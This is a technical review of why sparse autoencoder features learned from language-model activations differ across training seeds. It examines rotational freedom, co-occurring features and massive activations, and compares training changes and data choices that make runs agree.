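Dictionary size has no consistent effect on the share of features that are unstable. At layer 7 of GPT-2, increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents lowers the unstable share from 8.0% to 5.1%, although the number of unstable features rises from about 1,300 to 3,300. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the same increase raises the share from 6.2% to 46.8%. The geometric measurements below cover only layer 7 of GPT-2.

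### What the unstable features do

On average, an unstable feature fires on 0.18% of tokens and a stable one on 0.44%. Multiplying these rates by the number of features in each group gives about three unstable features and about 38 stable ones among the 64 latents active on a typical token.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much the features matter by masking them (setting their activations to zero). For every N stable features they masked, they masked 4N unstable ones in a separate test, because unstable features fire less often. The unstable sets therefore fired about 1.6 times as often in total as the stable sets. Masking the unstable features barely lowered the explained variance, while masking the stable ones lowered it much more. When the team fed the masked reconstructions back into GPT-2, the model's next-token predictions showed the same contrast.

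If a latent contributes little to the reconstruction, the loss depends little on its exact direction, so different seeds can settle on different directions with little increase in loss. This would be true whether the latents were a rotated basis, noise, or minor features that only some runs learn.

In an automatic pipeline, a language model wrote an explanation of each feature from examples. The word "substring" appeared in the explanations of 38.9% of the unstable features and 11.3% of the stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Typical unstable features fired on words starting with "Tor", on the substring "wr" or on words containing "cran". Stable ones fired on reflexive pronouns and constructions such as "so as to", among other things. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 sorted 100 features into the two classes with 88% accuracy.

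About 8% of the dictionary was still unstable after 10 billion tokens of training. By contrast, SAEs trained with the same settings on the activations of a randomly initialised GPT-2 had few stable features and many unstable ones over a wide range of matching thresholds. A shared data order and training procedure therefore do not produce agreement on their own, and the stable features reflect something in the trained model's activations.

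### A shared region of about 450 dimensions

To estimate how many dimensions a set of atoms fills, Gerasimov and colleagues compute its effective rank,

ER = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ),

where pₖ is the k-th singular value of the matrix of atoms, divided by the sum of all the singular values. Atoms spread evenly over r dimensions have an effective rank of r. Because larger sets tend to fill more dimensions, the researchers drew subsets of equal size from each class.

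| Features | Effective rank, as a share of 768 | In dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| No match in any other run | 0.59 | 451 |
| All unstable | 0.65 | 498 |
| All stable | 0.81 | 621 |
| At least 99% of runs match | 0.80 | 617 |

For comparison, 768 random directions in 768 dimensions would have an effective rank of about 0.80 of the full dimension, and 1,536 would have about 0.93. So the unstable atoms are more concentrated than the stable ones, but they still fill well over half the space.

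Unstable atoms also span much the same subspace in every run. By the projection measure described earlier, the main directions of one run's unstable atoms capture another run's unstable atoms almost as well as they capture that first run's own. The same holds for stable atoms.

The researchers also trained a logistic regression to identify unstable features from their atoms alone. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.73 for features with no match at all and 0.67 for those matched in at most 10% of runs. It worked nearly as well on atoms from a different run. Labelling every atom unstable would score only about 0.2, so unstable atoms differ from the rest in a reproducible way. But a logistic regression uses only an atom's component along a single direction, so this result shows that unstable atoms tend to differ from the rest along the same direction in different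 runs, not how they are arranged in the other dimensions.

### Is the region made of small rotating groups?

Gerasimov and colleagues infer from these results that instability comes mainly from each seed mixing the directions of a shared subspace differently. High overlap is less surprising for subspaces this large, because a random subspace of 451 dimensions contains 59% of the squared length of an average direction in GPT-2's activations, and one of 498 dimensions contains 65%. The paper gives a random baseline for its synthetic model but none for GPT-2. The overlap is probably still above chance, because a random subspace would not describe another run's atoms as well as that run's own main directions do.

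However, a shared region could arise without rotation. GPT-2's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which Gerasimov and colleagues mention as a possible source of the low rank. Their training procedure could add to the effect. When a latent has not fired for 20 batches, an auxiliary loss trains it to reconstruct the error that the active latents leave. The main directions of that error depend largely on the data, so even arbitrary latents would end up in similar directions in every run. Comparing unstable atoms across seeds in the SAEs trained on the random GPT-2 could help to check this, but the paper does not report that comparison. If those atoms also shared a region, the overlap would not be evidence of learned features.

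Pooling all unstable atoms, as noted earlier, can hide large differences between the subspaces spanned by smaller groups of atoms. Suppose that every run drew its unstable atoms at random from the same 450-dimensional subspace. With 1,600 atoms per run, each run would span the whole subspace, so the pooled overlap would be perfect. But a group of 12 atoms from one run would overlap with a group of 12 from another by only about 12/450, or 2.7%.

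The region also cannot rotate as a whole. Only about three unstable latents are active on a typical token, while the region has 450 dimensions. After a random rotation, the three largest coefficients would account for only about 6% of a vector's squared length, so the reconstruction error would rise sharply. Any freedom to rotate must therefore be limited to groups small enough for all their members to be active together.

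Small groups, though, recur too often to count as unstable. By the earlier figures for random rotations and signed cosines, an atom from a pair has a match in about half of the other runs, and one from a group of eight in 14%. A group needs at least 12 dimensions before the rate falls to 5%. Non-negative codes restrict the rotation, which would raise these rates further. Small rotating groups would therefore mostly belong to the 38% of features between the cut-offs, whose geometry Gerasimov and colleagues do not report. (An exception is possible if seeds choose among a few fixed bases and the anchor has a rare one.)

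Larger groups could still explain the unstable features, but then twelve or more unstable latents would fire together on at most about a quarter of tokens, and hardly any would fire on the rest. All the latents in a group would also respond to the same text, so their automatic explanations should be nearly identical. The published examples cover many different word fragments, although they are only a selection.

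Those examples suggest a different explanation. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, three times as many as the SAE has latents, so the SAE cannot have a separate atom for every token and has to group some of them, and different seeds could produce different groups. Some of the unstable features do seem to combine unrelated fragments, such as "wa" and "por". Two such runs would use the same region, where GPT-2 represents spelling, but one run's atoms would not be rotated versions of the other's. No experiment has compared these explanations in the same SAEs.

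Gerasimov and colleagues concede in their limitations section that their results "do not prove that every unstable feature in real models" arises this way. The calculations above also suggest that small groups of rotating atoms are one of the less likely explanations for features that almost never recur.

### Crowded atoms and atoms that fire together

Lim and colleagues found that crowded atoms recur more often than isolated ones, which seems to count against rotational freedom. They trained three SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70m, each with 8,192 latents, 64 of them active. The runs used different seeds but the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as stable if both other runs contained a match, and about 64% of features were stable.

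The study measured how well each statistic predicts stability by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature scores higher than a randomly chosen unstable one, where chance is 0.5. Crowding, the average cosine between an atom and its ten nearest neighbours, reached 0.816, while how often a feature fires reached only 0.610. A feature's contribution to the reconstruction reached 0.802, which agrees with the masking results for GPT-2. All six statistics together reached 0.869. Crowding was also the best single predictor on GPT-2 small, but with a lower AUROC of 0.698.

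Dense regions might produce more matches because they contain more atoms. Lim and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the entire other dictionary, which preserves its crowding but destroys any correspondence between the runs. No atom then had a match above 0.7. When they labelled the closest pairs as stable anyway, crowding predicted the labels no better than chance.

They also checked whether matched latents respond to the same text. The median correlation between a stable feature's activations and those of its match was 0.90, rising to 0.95 for the most crowded tenth of features. The median correlation was at most 0.03 for both the second-best match and the nearest neighbour in the feature's own dictionary. Lim and colleagues conclude that a match is the same feature in another run rather than an arbitrary direction in a shared subspace.

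The low correlation between neighbours shows that atoms can be close without their latents often firing together. If two latents each fire on 1% of tokens and their firing has a correlation of 0.03, each is active on only about 4% of the other's activations. The other 96% provide plenty of data for training to fix their directions. Under the L1 condition for a pair of features, their atoms could have a cosine as high as 0.96 and the true pair would still be a local minimum. Crowded atoms of this kind should therefore be stable under the co-occurrence account. The free pairs it predicts may be perpendicular, and the crowding score misses those.

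The score also does not show whether a region holds more atoms than dimensions. Twenty atoms spaced evenly around a plane have a crowding of 0.53. Eleven atoms that each combine one common direction with a direction of their own, in equal parts, have almost the same crowding, because each has a cosine of 0.5 with the other ten. These eleven atoms, however, are linearly independent and span 11 dimensions. Only the first set is ambiguous when three or more latents can be active. The study thus counts against the idea that dense packing alone leaves atoms free to rotate, but it does not contradict the synthetic test in which 20 features crowded into one plane became unstable.

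The firing test is also less conclusive about rotation than the correlation of 0.90 suggests. Two different latents that always fire on the same 1% of tokens, with sizes varying independently between 1 and 3, have a correlation of 0.92, so we would expect a high correlation between any two members of a co-occurrence group. The low figure for the second-best match is better evidence against rotation. If a perpendicular pair had turned by 30°, each atom's best match would have a cosine of 0.87, and for one of the two atoms the second-best match would have a cosine of 0.5 and fire on the same tokens. The median shows that this is not typical of stable features, but it cannot rule out that a minority of them rotated. Lim and colleagues did not test the unstable features, which are the ones Gerasimov and colleagues try to explain.

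Another result from the study fits the idea that rotational freedom appears when many latents can be active at once. With k raised from 64 to 256, only 3.4% of latents were stable, or about 16% of those that fired. Codes are guaranteed to be unique only if the dictionary's spark exceeds 2k. Pythia-70m's activations have 512 dimensions, so the spark is at most 513, and k = 256 is the largest value for which this guarantee is possible. But most latents in these SAEs never fired, so poor training may also have contributed to the low stability.

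A match at 0.7 does not mean that two latents are interchangeable, either. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on models that process images. Li removed a feature's contribution from the model's activations, did the same with its closest counterpart in another run, and compared the effects on the output. The second removal nearly reproduced the first for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. These pairs included weak matches. For latents with equally strong activations overall, the squared difference between their contributions, relative to the size of the first, is

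2 − 2cρ,

where c is the cosine between the atoms and ρ the cosine between their activations across inputs. Even at c = ρ = 0.9, this is 0.38, above the limit of 0.25 that Li uses. Some of the features that count as stable may thus have turned by a moderate angle from run to run.

### A group that fires together

The direct test would group latents by how they fire together and then compare the groups' subspaces across seeds. A limited search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no such study. Delisle and Tan (2026) come closest in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, but they selected latents by direction, not co-activation.

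Massive activations are extremely large values that many language models produce in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first token of a text. In GPT-2's middle layer, they put about 97% of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with 3,072 latents and k = 64 on this layer. Each run had about 65 latents that pointed partly along this direction, and only about 3% of these latents recurred in another run.

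On the 1.4% of tokens with the largest activations, an average of 63 of the 64 active latents had at least this degree of alignment, compared with fewer than three on all other tokens. These latents behave like a co-occurrence group on the high-activation tokens, but about three quarters of the group's activations occur on the other tokens because those are far more common.

The way these latents work together leads to an instability other than rotation. Let v be the dominant direction and u any direction perpendicular to it. The atoms 0.5v + 0.87u and 0.5v − 0.87u, each with an activation of 10, add up to 10v because their components along u cancel. Another run can do the same with a direction u′ perpendicular to both v and u. Both pairs reconstruct the input exactly, and no cosine between them exceeds 0.25. But the planes they span share only v, so their overlap is 0.5 instead of 1. Delisle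 and Tan prove that infinitely many TopK SAEs can reconstruct a signal along one direction in this way. With 64 atoms per run, the overlap could be as low as 1/64. An L1 penalty would favor a single atom along v, which needs an activation of only 10, over a pair whose activations sum to 20.

Delisle and Tan also compared the spans of a wider set of latents across five seeds. They included every latent whose squared cosine with the dominant direction was more than five times the dictionary's median, which gave 455 latents in GPT-2. Unlike Gerasimov and colleagues, they report the overlap expected for random subspaces of the same size. The last column below gives the overlap above chance as a share of the largest possible excess.

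| Model | Dimensions of the span | Overlap across seeds | Random subspaces | Share of the possible excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 455 | 0.683 | 0.592 | 22% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 713 | 0.591 | 0.350 | 37% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 114 | 0.274 | 0.029 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 935 | 0.601 | 0.311 | 42% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 141 | 0.358 | 0.041 | 33% |

The GPT-2 span is almost the same size as the region of unstable features in the other study. Most of its overlap of 0.683 is due to chance, so raw overlap can be misleading at that size. In all nine models that Delisle and Tan compared, the spans overlapped more than random ones but were far from identical. A baseline that accounted for the uneven variance of the activations would probably reduce the excess over chance.

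They also tested whether other solutions for these latents are equally good. They reset the group to random values, kept the rest of the dictionary fixed and trained only the group for 5,000 steps. None of 40 attempts across eight models came within 1% of the reconstruction error that the original group reached with the same amount of extra training. This is some evidence against a flat loss, but the test favours the original group, because the rest of the dictionary had adapted to it.

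These latents are also important, unlike most unstable features. Of the 50 GPT-2 latents whose removal most increased the model's prediction error, 47 had no match in another run. Across the whole dictionary, important features were still slightly more reproducible than unimportant ones, as in the masking experiment.

The mechanism probably explains only a small part of the instability that Gerasimov and colleagues measured. Delisle and Tan found about 65 such latents in GPT-2 whether the dictionary had 1,536 or 6,144 latents. If Gerasimov and colleagues' 16,384-latent SAEs contain a similar number, these latents would make up about 4% of the unstable features. The SAEs may also contain none, since they explain 89% of the variance, compared with over 99% for Delisle and Tan's, which suggests that massive activations had much less weight in their training data. Removing the dominant direction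 before training also barely changes the overall match rate in Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 dictionaries, which is 44% with the direction removed and 47% without removal. Nobody appears to have measured whether the remaining unmatched latents that fire together span the same subspace in another run.

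## Which changes to training or data make runs agree, and what does agreement show?

Runs may agree because the data determine a single set of atoms, because the training procedure has a rule that picks one of several equally good bases, or because every run makes the same error. Agreement is evidence for the atoms only in the first case, so a method that raises the match rate needs a second check, such as a comparison with known features. Numbers without a named source come from direct calculation.

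### Penalties and budgets

The simplest change is to the sparsity rule. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found that two kinds of SAE trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at the same level of sparsity. Among TopK SAEs, raising k lowered the overlap and longer training raised it. Gerasimov and colleagues compared more types of SAE at layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents.

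| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
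| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The L1 SAE may be more stable than the TopK SAE partly because it explains less variance, but it remains more stable when the two explain similar amounts. With 91 active latents, the L1 SAE explains almost as much variance as the TopK SAE with 32, yet its share of unstable features is about nine times smaller. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each latent, explain as much variance as the TopK SAE (90.2%) with a third as many unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest this is partly because JumpReLU training also includes a sparsity penalty. They attribute most of the seed dependence to the hard limit on active latents, whether it applies to each token or to a whole batch, because TopK and BatchTopK give nearly the same results.

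Besides the spare places described earlier, a likely reason is that an L1 penalty depends on the size of every coefficient, though neither study tests this. Two codes that reproduce an input exactly and fit within the budget have the same TopK loss, even if one uses much larger coefficients that partly cancel. An L1 penalty favours the code with smaller coefficients. However, this sensitivity to size can also lead every seed to the same wrong basis, as it did when coefficient sizes were light-tailed.

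Lowering k also makes TopK runs agree more, but it can make the atoms less accurate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that SAEs mix correlated features when k is too small, and find that most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents. Lowering k from 80 to 32 could therefore halve the share of unstable atoms while making the atoms match the features less closely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a proxy metric for choosing k. It finds the correct value in toy models, and in language-model SAEs its choice coincides with the best results on sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents predict a known concept.

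Paulo and Belrose note that absorption becomes more common and disagreement between seeds less common with fewer active latents and longer training. They conclude that absorption is not the main cause of seed dependence. This fits the earlier calculation, in which every seed should learn the same absorbed atom.

### Ordered latents

A HierarchicalTopK SAE must reconstruct each input under several budgets at once. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, use a related idea to give the latents a fixed order. During training, the decoder often receives only the first ℓ latents, and the loss averages the error over many values of ℓ:

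Σ p(ℓ) · ‖X − D₁…ℓ Z₁…ℓ‖².

The most useful atoms must therefore come first. In a linear autoencoder with perpendicular atoms, this loss selects the principal directions in order of variance, whereas the ordinary loss determines only their subspace. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design, use only a few prefix lengths, so latents within a block remain interchangeable.

An order can remove rotational freedom without finding the true axes. Suppose two perpendicular features are active together on 5% of inputs, with sizes that vary independently between 1 and 3, and the codes can be negative. If a pair of perpendicular atoms is rotated by θ, dropping the second atom leaves an average squared error of

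4.33 − 4 sin 2θ

on those inputs. The error is 4.33 on the true axes and 0.33 at 45°. Every run would therefore learn the sum of the two features first and their difference second.

Wang, Quach and colleagues state a theorem that the true dictionary, ordered by frequency, is the only minimum of the loss when codes are non-negative and the spark condition holds. A small example contradicts this. Suppose two features with a cosine of 0.9 never fire together, and fire with size 1 on 51% and 49% of inputs. One latent is active at a time, and training uses prefixes of one and two atoms equally often. The true dictionary makes no error with both atoms, but with only the first it fails to reconstruct any input that contains the second feature, so its loss averages 0.245 over the two prefix lengths. A single atom halfway between the features, used for every input, has a loss of 0.05. Short prefixes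 act as narrow dictionaries, so they encourage the hedging described earlier.

In the main synthetic test, with 100 features in 80 dimensions and five active per input, ordering still helped. The average cosine between matched atoms from different seeds was 0.664 for ordered SAEs and 0.572 for TopK SAEs, and the average cosine with the true atoms was 0.814 and 0.479, respectively. The ordered SAEs also had the lowest reconstruction error, which surprised the researchers because ordering restricts the possible solutions. In a second synthetic test, with 32 features in 16 dimensions, ordered SAEs recovered the order of the features better than TopK SAEs did, but they did not recover the features themselves any better.

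Results on language models were mixed. With 4,096 latents on Gemma 2 2B, the ordered SAEs agreed more across runs on their early latents, but Matryoshka SAEs agreed more over the whole dictionary. On Pythia-70M, the ordered SAEs fell behind one Matryoshka variant after only about the first 128 latents.

### Atoms tied to the data

Another way to restrict the solutions is to build each atom from actual inputs. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, write the dictionary, with one atom per row, as

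D = WC + Λ.

The rows of C are fixed points that represent the data. In practice, they are 32,000 cluster centres. The entries of W are non-negative and each of its rows sums to 1, so every row of WC is a weighted average of these points. The correction Λ lets atoms move a small distance outside the region that the points enclose. Training adjusts W and Λ. This relaxed version is called RA-SAE.

This constraint favours mixtures when features never fire alone. In the earlier example, two features are always active together, with sizes between 1 and 3, so no input lies closer than 18.4° to either true axis. Atoms that are averages of those inputs cannot reach the axes, and the only pair that covers all the inputs lies along the edges of the data. Every run would return the same two mixtures, as with an L1 penalty and non-negative codes. The constraint allows the true atoms only if the data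 include inputs where each feature fires alone or Λ is large enough.

Fel and colleagues measured agreement on DINOv2, an image model, as the average cosine between matched atoms. They also tested correctness on twelve sets of image collages. Each collage showed four objects from a known pool of 9 to 20, and the dictionary had one latent per object in the pool. The score is how accurately the best single latent detects whether an object is present.

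| Method | Variance explained | Agreement across runs | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 81.4% |
| L1 SAE | 83.9% | 0.710 | 80.5% |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 76.5% |
| RA-SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 94.5% |

Convex NMF, an older factorisation method that also builds its atoms from averages of the data, agreed most across runs but detected the objects least well. Principal component analysis, which returns the same axes every time, scored 79.8%, also below the TopK SAE. RA-SAE did well on both measures, so agreement is not the only evidence for it. If the twelve pools contain 9, 10 and so on up to 20 objects, always answering "absent" would score about 71%, which makes RA-SAE's lead over the TopK SAE larger than it first appears. But the collages combine objects freely, so the test does not include pairs that always occur together.

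Part of the agreement may also come from the setup. The published pseudocode keeps C fixed and starts W as an identity matrix, so each atom starts at the cluster centre with the same index. If all runs use the same centres, they start with the same atoms. Computing new centres for each run and starting W at random would show how much the setup contributes to the agreement.

RA-SAE's atoms are also more alike than TopK's. Its dictionary has a stable rank of 5.9, compared with 141.6 for TopK. By the usual definition of stable rank, a single direction accounts for 17% of the atoms' total squared length in RA-SAE and 0.7% in TopK. A shared direction raises the cosine similarity between atoms that otherwise have little in common.

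An average cosine can also be hard to interpret. Fel and colleagues take the value of about 0.5 for TopK to mean, as a first approximation, that half the concepts recur and half are new, but the average would be the same if every atom turned by 60°. The method has not yet been shown to work well on language models, where Gerasimov and colleagues tried it and could not reach competitive reconstruction.

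### Weight penalties and smaller dictionaries

Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty on the encoder and decoder weights, in addition to the sparsity rule for the codes. Because their decoder atoms have a fixed length, a squared (L2) penalty affects only the encoder. Rotating a pair of latents together with their encoder weights leaves the sum of squares unchanged, so this penalty alone cannot distinguish between rotated bases. An L1 weight penalty depends on the rotation, but it favours weights that line up with individual pixels or neurons, and the features need not lie along those axes.

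On handwritten digits, an L2 penalty raised the number of latents that pass the strict matching rule from 27 to 197, or from 1.7% to 12.5% of all latents. With the penalty, 22.5% of the latents still in use passed.

The same change seems larger on Pythia-70M, but it is partly due to a smaller dictionary. Among the latents still in use, the strictly shared fraction rose from under 2% to about 35%. But with k = 40, the penalty cut the number in use from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared latents would have gone from at most 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but did not train one. If they are right, the penalty mainly selects a dictionary size.

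They also tested the latents by adding their atoms to the model's activations and checking whether the generated text changed as expected. The success rate rose from 6.3% without the penalty to 13.0% with it. These rates include only latents that received a valid explanation, which were all 300 sampled latents without the penalty but only 185 of 300 with it. Counting the other 115 as failures would lower the rate with the penalty to 8.0%.

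### Keeping the atoms that recur

Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the atoms of many independently trained SAEs, going through them one by one and discarding any atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to one already in the pool. They then built new SAEs from the 16,384 atoms that recurred most often and trained them for about 2 million more tokens.

These SAEs had far fewer unstable features and explained almost as much variance as the originals. On four standard tests of SAE quality, two scores rose slightly and two fell. SAEs built from the atoms that recurred least did worse than a randomly initialised SAE trained on the same number of tokens. The researchers also tried a loss that gives more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little. This reduced instability too, but the resulting SAEs explained substantially less variance. The researchers caution that the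 favourable result applies to pooling many runs and does not show that a single run can achieve the same.

A true feature that often fires alone will recur across runs, but so will an absorbed feature or any other mixture that the loss favours in every run, and the selection does not distinguish between them. If each run covers a plane with two atoms but rotates them differently, that plane could contribute up to seven atoms to the pool, because at most seven atoms in a plane can be more than 45.6° apart. These atoms recur less often than atoms with fixed directions, so the selection may drop them. The new dictionary would then agree better because it leaves out part of the plane.

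The further training offers some evidence of this tension. In one example, all the selected atoms started with a recurrence rate of about 0.3 or more, but some moved towards directions that recur less often. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions help reconstruction. One could also build two pools from separate sets of runs and compare the atoms they keep and the subspaces they lose.

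### Signed codes, conditioning and a stronger encoder

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* brings SAEs closer to classical dictionary learning with three changes. The first lets codes be negative and keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values. The second adds a penalty on the cosines between atoms that compete for the same input. The third replaces the encoder's single step with five, so that the choice of each latent can depend on the others.

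The second change adds a penalty meant to improve the dictionary's conditioning, meaning how close co-occurring atoms are to perpendicular. For two atoms at an angle φ, the penalty is cos² φ. It is zero for every perpendicular pair, so it discourages shears but does not constrain rotations.

The synthetic data had 4,096 features in 768 dimensions. The table gives the average absolute cosine between matched atoms from different runs. Each row adds one change to the row above.

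| SAE | Synthetic, independent directions | Synthetic, clustered directions | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.633 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| With signed codes | 0.935 | 0.804 | 0.873 | 0.862 |
| With the conditioning penalty | 0.933 | 0.843 | 0.858 | 0.846 |
| With the five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.932 | 0.797 | 0.807 |

Much of the first gain on synthetic data probably comes from removing a mismatch between the SAE and the data. The true coefficients are negative half the time, so an SAE with non-negative codes needs two opposite atoms per feature but has only one latent for each. With all three changes, runs on the simpler data agree almost perfectly on both atoms and codes.

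On real activations, runs of the full method agree less than runs of an ordinary TopK SAE, although the full method has the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement mainly to optimisation. Co-occurrence could also contribute, but the synthetic tests cannot show whether it does, because no two features in them co-occur often. The tests draw all coefficients independently and keep only the 40 largest. When one feature is active, any other is active only about 1% of the time.

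The experiments also show that runs can agree on atoms without agreeing on codes. With signed codes on Pythia, matched latents fired on much the same inputs, and the sets of active latents in two runs had an overlap of 0.631. When Nelson and colleagues kept the dictionaries but computed the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, a step-by-step search for a sparse code, the overlap fell to 0.398. If the dictionaries determined the codes, the codes from the search should have agreed across runs at least as well as those from the encoders. Some of the agreement therefore seems to come from the simple form that both encoders share.

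### Inputs that separate the features

New inputs can add information about how to divide a group that always fires together, which none of these changes does. In the example of two features that accompany each other on 98% of their activations, a corpus of a billion inputs contains 2 million solo activations. Adding 18 million more, half for each feature, would make the pull towards the true axes about ten times as strong and raise the excess L1 penalty at 45° from 0.8% to 7%.

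For any two features, the new inputs have to include each one without the other. If French never occurs without legal text, adding more legal text in English does little to fix the French atom. The corpus needs French text that isn't legal, such as recipes or letters. A larger group does not need a separate type of input for every feature. Five types of input are enough for eight features, for example, if each feature is active on just two types and no two features have the same pair. Five types give ten possible pairs, so there are enough for all eight features. Each feature is then active on at least one type of input where any given other feature is not.

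Researchers would still have to check that such text separates the activations. If a French recipe still activates both directions, then what a person considers two features may be a single feature in the model. The training objective must also make use of the new inputs. Adding inputs that contain only one of the features would not help a TopK SAE with a spare slot unless training also included a penalty or used a smaller k.

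There is little direct evidence on how changing the data affects agreement. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a study by Cho and colleagues, which reports that SAEs agree more across seeds when trained on text that the language model itself generated. Cho and colleagues suggest this is because ordinary training text can lie partly outside what the model normally handles. A direct test of rotational freedom would add or remove solo activations for a chosen group of features and keep everything else fixed. If the data determine the axes, agreement within that group should rise when solo activations are added and fall when they are removed.

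### Penalising the length of a group

When no such inputs exist, an alternative is to treat the subspace as the unit. Wang, Quach and colleagues list group sparsity among the proposed ways to reduce instability. A group penalty replaces the sum of absolute coefficients within each group G by their Euclidean length:

λ Σ ‖z_G‖.

As in independent subspace analysis, rotation within a group does not change this length. With perpendicular atoms and signed codes, every rotation gives the same group penalty on every input, no matter how often the features fire alone. The penalty therefore does not make the atoms within a group agree across seeds, though it does encourage few groups to be active. Runs should be compared by the overlap of their subspaces.

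Someone still has to decide which latents form a group. A length is never greater than the corresponding sum, so merging latents never raises the penalty, and training would merge everything it could. A larger group thus needs an extra charge. Take two perpendicular features with independent Gaussian sizes, and multiply the length by a weight w if they form a group. The average penalties are

- w · (1.25·P(both) + 0.80·q) as a group
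- 1.60·P(both) + 0.80·q as separate latents.

With w = 1.1, grouping two features gives a lower penalty if both are active on more than 27% of the inputs that activate either. With w = 1.2, the threshold is 63%, and above about w = 1.27 grouping never lowers the penalty. By choosing the weight w, the researcher therefore decides how much two features must co-occur to become one unit, rather than learning this from the data.

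The drawback is that the penalty ignores any evidence about the axes. After finding the groups, one could look for that evidence separately, using solo activations or an ICA method that suits the sizes. If neither identifies a basis, the result would be only the subspace.

### When agreement supports a basis

Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue in *Position* that the field should prioritize consistency and measure it routinely, because researchers cannot build on features that change from run to run. In their synthetic tests, the average similarity between runs was a reliable proxy for how well the runs recovered the true features. On language-model activations, more consistent features also had more similar explanations.

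Their case is strong in one direction, because runs that recover the true features accurately must agree. If two runs each have an atom with a cosine of 0.95 to the same true feature, the cosine between those atoms is at least 0.8. If the cosine between two atoms is only 0.3, they cannot both have a cosine above 0.81 to the same feature. So when both runs have a latent for a feature and those latents disagree, at least one of them is inaccurate. Nelson and colleagues similarly call consistency a prerequisite for recovering the true features.

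Runs can agree with one another without recovering the true features. Agreement may fail as a proxy for accuracy where the loss favours mixtures, as with composed features, even if it works on data with identifiable features. Even in the main synthetic test of ordered latents, the plain TopK SAEs were more similar to one another (0.572) than to the true dictionary (0.479). Similarly, convex NMF agreed most across runs but did worst on the synthetic image collages.

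Shared starting weights can also create agreement. Wang, Quach and colleagues trained pairs of ordered SAEs from the same seed on two different text datasets, and the average similarity of their atoms reached 0.8. They suspect that the later latents had barely moved from their initial values. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about a study that matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, because all the SAEs in the collection it used started from the same seed. Mutual Feature Regularization trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar features, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

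We can test for such causes by changing them. If atoms depend on a convention, they should change with a different order of latents, new cluster centres or a different weight penalty. A bias that all runs share is harder to detect because it remains when the seed changes. Comparing an L1 SAE with a TopK SAE may reveal it, but both can be biased toward the same mixture, so tests with known features are still needed.

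How the language model uses its activations may provide evidence that the activations alone do not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting stability across seeds and describing SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition. It also recommends testing whether removing a feature removes the corresponding concept from the model's responses, and whether the feature has effects unrelated to that concept. For a rotated pair, these tests could distinguish bases with the same training loss. If later layers use the legal and French directions separately, removing the legal atom should change only the legal content, whereas removing an atom at 45° should change both the legal and the French content. If no basis gives separate effects, the model may use the plane as a whole.
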